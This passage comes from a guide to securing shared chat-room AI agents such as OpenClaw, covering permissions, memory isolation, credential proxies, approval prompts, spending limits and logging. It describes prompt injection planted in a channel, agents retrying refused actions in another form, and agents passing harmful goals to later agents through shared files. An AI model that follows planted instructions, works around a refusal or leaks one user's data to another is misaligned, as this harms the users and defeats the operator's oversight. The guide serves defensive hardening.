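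Moltis, another agent platform, has the opposite default. On its Telegram and Slack accounts, it denies all tools outside the operator's direct chat until the operator changes an account-wide setting. New users may be disappointed by the bot at first, but this default prevents operators from accidentally giving a whole room shell access.

*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that OpenClaw doesn't natively support fine-grained permissions for each user. That conflicts with the `toolsBySender` setting, which IMDA may have overlooked or which may be newer than the May 14 study. The criticism still holds for data, because a sender who is allowed to use the file tool can reach any file the tool can. Outside a sandbox, the agent has the same access as the computer account that installed it.

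Permissions based on the sender also don't authenticate the other text in the model's input, a gap that OpenClaw acknowledges. The instruction Rex planted in #releases would still reach a run that has Marta's tools. Kodathala's aiAuthZ, which uses a separate machine to check the sender of each tool call, has the same gap.

### Separate sessions, memory and credentials

OpenClaw's `per-channel-peer` setting keeps direct messages from sharing one session by giving each sender a separate session on each platform. This also separates Marta's Telegram and Discord conversations, unless the owner links her two accounts.

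The alternative, trusting the model to remember who may know what, tends to go badly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that most language models learn to talk with one user at a time and have no reliable record of whose information is whose. It cites work by Mireshghallah and colleagues, who found that models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks that involved summarizing meetings with several parties, despite explicit privacy instructions. Meetings differ from direct messages, but the figure is high enough that a line in the bot's instructions shouldn't be the only safeguard keeping Marta's messages from Tomas.

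Separate sessions don't help if the bot searches one shared memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study, MemLeak, that traced disclosures between users to shared-memory searches that returned another user's entries. The survey also reports that when researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents with harmful goals passed those goals to later agents through shared files. So an owner who wants to keep two groups apart has to separate the memory and the working folder too. The bot then can't help Tomas with what it learned from Marta, which may make it much less useful to a project team.

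Credentials need to be kept from the model as well as from other users. In Anthropic's Claude Tag, each thread in a shared room gets its own sandbox, and the organization's stored keys stay outside it. When Claude queries a sales database, the request passes through a proxy that checks the destination and adds the key. According to Anthropic, neither the model nor the sandbox receives the key, so a trick question can't make Claude reveal it.

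Claude can still use the key for anything the key permits, so the account behind it should have few permissions. The proxy carries only web traffic, so it doesn't work with databases that use their own protocols. Still, the arrangement makes recovery simpler, because an intruder who loses access to the bot doesn't have a working password.

### Confirming consequential actions

A confirmation step holds an action until a person approves it. It is most useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment or a deletion without a backup. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on its host computer without asking, so an owner who wants confirmation has to turn it on. The project describes this default as intentional for a bot with one trusted operator.

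According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced*, the program gives a command awaiting approval an ID and posts a prompt. An approver answers with `/approve`, the ID and one of three decisions: allow once, allow always or deny. If no one answers, the request expires after 30 minutes by default and the command doesn't run.

An approval covers the exact command, the folder it runs in and its environment. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to a snapshot of that file, so that nobody can get a harmless script approved and then replace it. When it can't identify exactly one file, it refuses to run the command.

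#### Who can answer the prompt

On Slack and Microsoft Teams, anyone authorized to use commands in a chat can by default approve a request that started there. Since an asterisk in the allowlist can authorize everyone, a stranger in an open room might be able to approve their own request. On Discord and Telegram, only named approvers can answer the approval prompt, though everyone in the room may see it. Chat SDK, a toolkit for building chat bots, likewise advises developers to name the approvers for anything consequential.

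Naming Marta as the approver doesn't help against someone who has stolen her account. Claude Code's permission relay, for example, uses the same sender allowlist for messages to Claude and answers to permission prompts. A thief with Marta's Telegram account can therefore ask Claude to delete a folder, receive the prompt with its code, and reply "yes".

The prompt also appears in Marta's terminal, but this adds little protection because Anthropic applies whichever answer arrives first, so a thief can approve while she is asleep. Some decisions, including whether to trust a project, can be made only at the terminal, and a "yes" from the phone covers only one tool call. OpenClaw's "allow always" can leave a standing permission that the owner would have to find and remove after a theft.

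Even Marta may not see enough on her phone to judge a request. Anthropic's sample program sends her the tool's name and a description, and Claude usually writes the description for a shell command. If planted text has misled Claude, that description may mislead her too. Developers can add a preview of the command itself, but Claude Code cuts it off at 200 characters. Long commands are better left until she is back at the computer.

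| Where the approval has to come from | Could a thief with only Marta's chat account approve? | Could a thief with her unlocked phone approve? | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account that made the request | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Marta's second account, on the same phone | No | Probably | Another account to protect |
| A terminal on the bot's computer | No | No, unless the phone can control that computer | Work stops while she is away |
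| A colleague's account | No | No | A wait, and some of the colleague's time |

These answers assume that the account making a request can't also approve it. Forwarding OpenClaw's approval prompt from Slack to Telegram, for example, doesn't by itself remove the right to approve in Slack. NVIDIA separates requesting from approving in NemoClaw, its version of OpenClaw. The operator can chat with the agent over Telegram, but approves connections to unlisted internet hosts in a terminal program. This protects network access but doesn't limit what the agent does with files it can already reach.

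If a bot has shell access, requiring its owner to use the terminal for a few actions seems worth the inconvenience. A traveling owner could use a second account on another device instead.

#### People who approve everything

Approval works only if someone reads the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information.

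One of the paper's examples is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it does whatever the script contains. OpenClaw's snapshot would keep the script from changing after approval, but it wouldn't show Marta what she had approved.

A long run of approvals may not show that the bot should have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. It also notes that agents try another way after a refusal, so a tired person may face the same request in a different form.

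In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents. They found that users often had to choose between repeated prompts and an automated reviewer whose reasoning they couldn't see. Rules written in advance didn't always fit the situations where they were later applied.

The bot should ask for approval rarely and say what will happen if the user agrees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating what the user wanted, tying the review to the exact action and stating the combined consequence. If the prompt reads "Delete 214 release files, with no backup", Marta can see what she would be approving. The program has to enforce the pause because, as IMDA warns, a model can forget an instruction to ask first. IMDA also recommends testing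 what the agent does after a refusal, which people probably test less often than approval.

### Rate and spending limits

Every run costs money, and an admitted sender can start many of them. If five people may each start 20 runs a day and the owner caps each run at 50 cents, the bot can't cost more than $50 a day. The cap on each run matters because a single request can keep the model working for hours.

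On a public server with 5,000 members, the same limits allow up to $50,000 of spending a day, so a public bot also needs a limit on its total spending. If that limit is $50 a day, five accounts that use their full allowance can make the bot unavailable to everyone else until the next day. The owner could reserve part of the budget for staff, or accept the interruption to avoid a larger bill.

Limiting what the bot does can matter more than limiting how often people write to it. A limit on incoming messages probably wouldn't have stopped Ash from emailing accusations to its full mailing list. A limit of five outgoing emails an hour would have contained most of the harm, though it would also have delayed a legitimate announcement.

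pkg.go.dev's *policy* (2026) documents a small software package that can limit each sender's use of tools. IMDA recommends sending outgoing requests through a proxy that enforces rate limits, where the agent can't change them. It offers no measurements, but the arithmetic makes a fair case for some ceiling, particularly on a paid model.

### Logs, alerts and revocation

A log can help someone stop further harmful actions sooner, though it doesn't prevent the first one. For each tool call, a useful log records the sender's ID, the room, the details of the call and who approved it. OpenClaw also records which rule blocked a tool. Repeated blocked calls from one account are a good reason to alert the owner.

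IMDA found that OpenClaw by default writes its log to a temporary folder that the computer clears when it restarts. IMDA recommends a permanent location, and wants logging and the emergency stop to be outside the agent's control. Otherwise, an agent with shell access might delete the log, even if someone had only asked it to free up disk space.

Reading only the bot's answers can miss leaks of private information. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models in systems where several agents work together, and recorded 4,979 runs involving health, financial, legal and corporate information. Private information leaked into final answers in 27.2% of cases and into the agents' messages to one another in 68.8%. An audit of the answers alone missed 41.7% of the violations. A single bot has fewer hidden messages, but its tool calls can carry private data that never appears in the room.

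The log contains everyone's requests, so few people should be able to read it, and the owner should delete old entries.

If someone steals Marta's account, the owner should remove her ID, stop her tasks, cancel standing approvals and replace any keys the bot could read. A change to `gatewayPolicy` wouldn't take effect quickly enough without a restart. After a serious compromise, IMDA recommends rebuilding the whole environment from a clean copy, which is much easier if the owner has practiced it once.

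### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning one operator or a team whose members trust each other. The measures above can reduce mistakes and limit damage inside that boundary, but OpenClaw doesn't claim to keep hostile users apart. Its session IDs route messages to the right conversation but don't authorize anyone, and it describes command approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent.

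OpenClaw accepts one bot for a whole company team if the bot's work is strictly business and it runs on a dedicated machine. *Slack allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) also advises against sharing a gateway among people who don't trust each other, as general hardening alongside the fix for the display-name flaw.

People share gateways anyway because they then have only one bot account to set up, one program to update, and one memory that already contains the project's context. The blogger liyouqi first tried to separate several users inside one gateway by labeling their sessions, then concluded that labels couldn't replace authorization. For 5 to 20 people, the blogger settled on a single computer running a separate OpenClaw container for each isolated instance.

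OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental tool that gives each customer or group a complete gateway in its own container, with separate files, keys and chat accounts, and with limits on memory and processor use. The containers can connect to the internet freely unless the owner restricts them. Whoever runs the host computer can read everything in them, so groups that don't trust that person need separate machines. Several gateways can't share one bot account, so there are more accounts to manage.

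Convenience is a good argument for sharing one bot within a team that already shares its files. Tomas learns little from the bot's records that he couldn't find on the team's own drive. The argument is much weaker for two client companies. Sharing saves a few hours of setup, but the same program then protects both companies' transcripts and keys, so a flaw in it could expose both. By late April 2026, according to IMDA, the vulnerability tracker OpenCVE listed over 400 flaws in OpenClaw, more than ten of them critical.

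Five friends who share a bot may trust each other completely, but if somebody steals one friend's account, the thief may be able to reach the other four's conversations through the bot.

### Three deployments

These choices assume that each bot has its own gateway and that the team's room has no guests.

| | Personal assistant with shell access | Team bot in one company room | Public support bot |
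|---|---|---|---|
| List type | Sender allowlist with only the owner; rooms disabled | Room allowlist; a separate list of people who may make changes | Room allowlist open to every sender; direct messages disabled |
| Identifier | The owner's permanent user ID | Slack workspace, room and user IDs | Server and room IDs |
| Context rule | The owner's conversation only, with forwarded text marked as outside material | Full room history | Full room history |
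| Tools | Shell and files in a sandbox, without the owner's saved passwords | Read-only access to data every member may see; changes only for named senders | Search of public documentation |
| Confirmation | At the terminal, for deletions, payments and commands outside the sandbox | By a named colleague who didn't make the request | None; staff handle refunds and account changes themselves |
| Main remaining risk | A page or file the owner asks the bot to read contains an instruction | One member's text steers a run that a named sender starts | Wrong answers, and strangers using up the budget |

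The personal assistant admits the fewest senders and has the most dangerous tools. The sandbox and the terminal are meant to limit the damage if the owner asks it to read a malicious web page, and they also limit what a thief could do after taking over the owner's chat account. The thief could still read anything the assistant is allowed to read without confirmation.

In the team's room, where every member passes the list, a colleague's approval protects better than filtering the context, because it comes after all the text has affected the model and just before anything changes. If the team invites a contractor, the owner should switch to the stricter settings that suit #releases.

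The support bot needs no confirmation step because it takes no consequential actions. If the company later wants it to issue refunds, the bot should prepare the request and a staff member should make the payment in a separate system. Customers will wait longer and some will complain, but if a stranger talks the bot into a refund, the bot will only draft a request.
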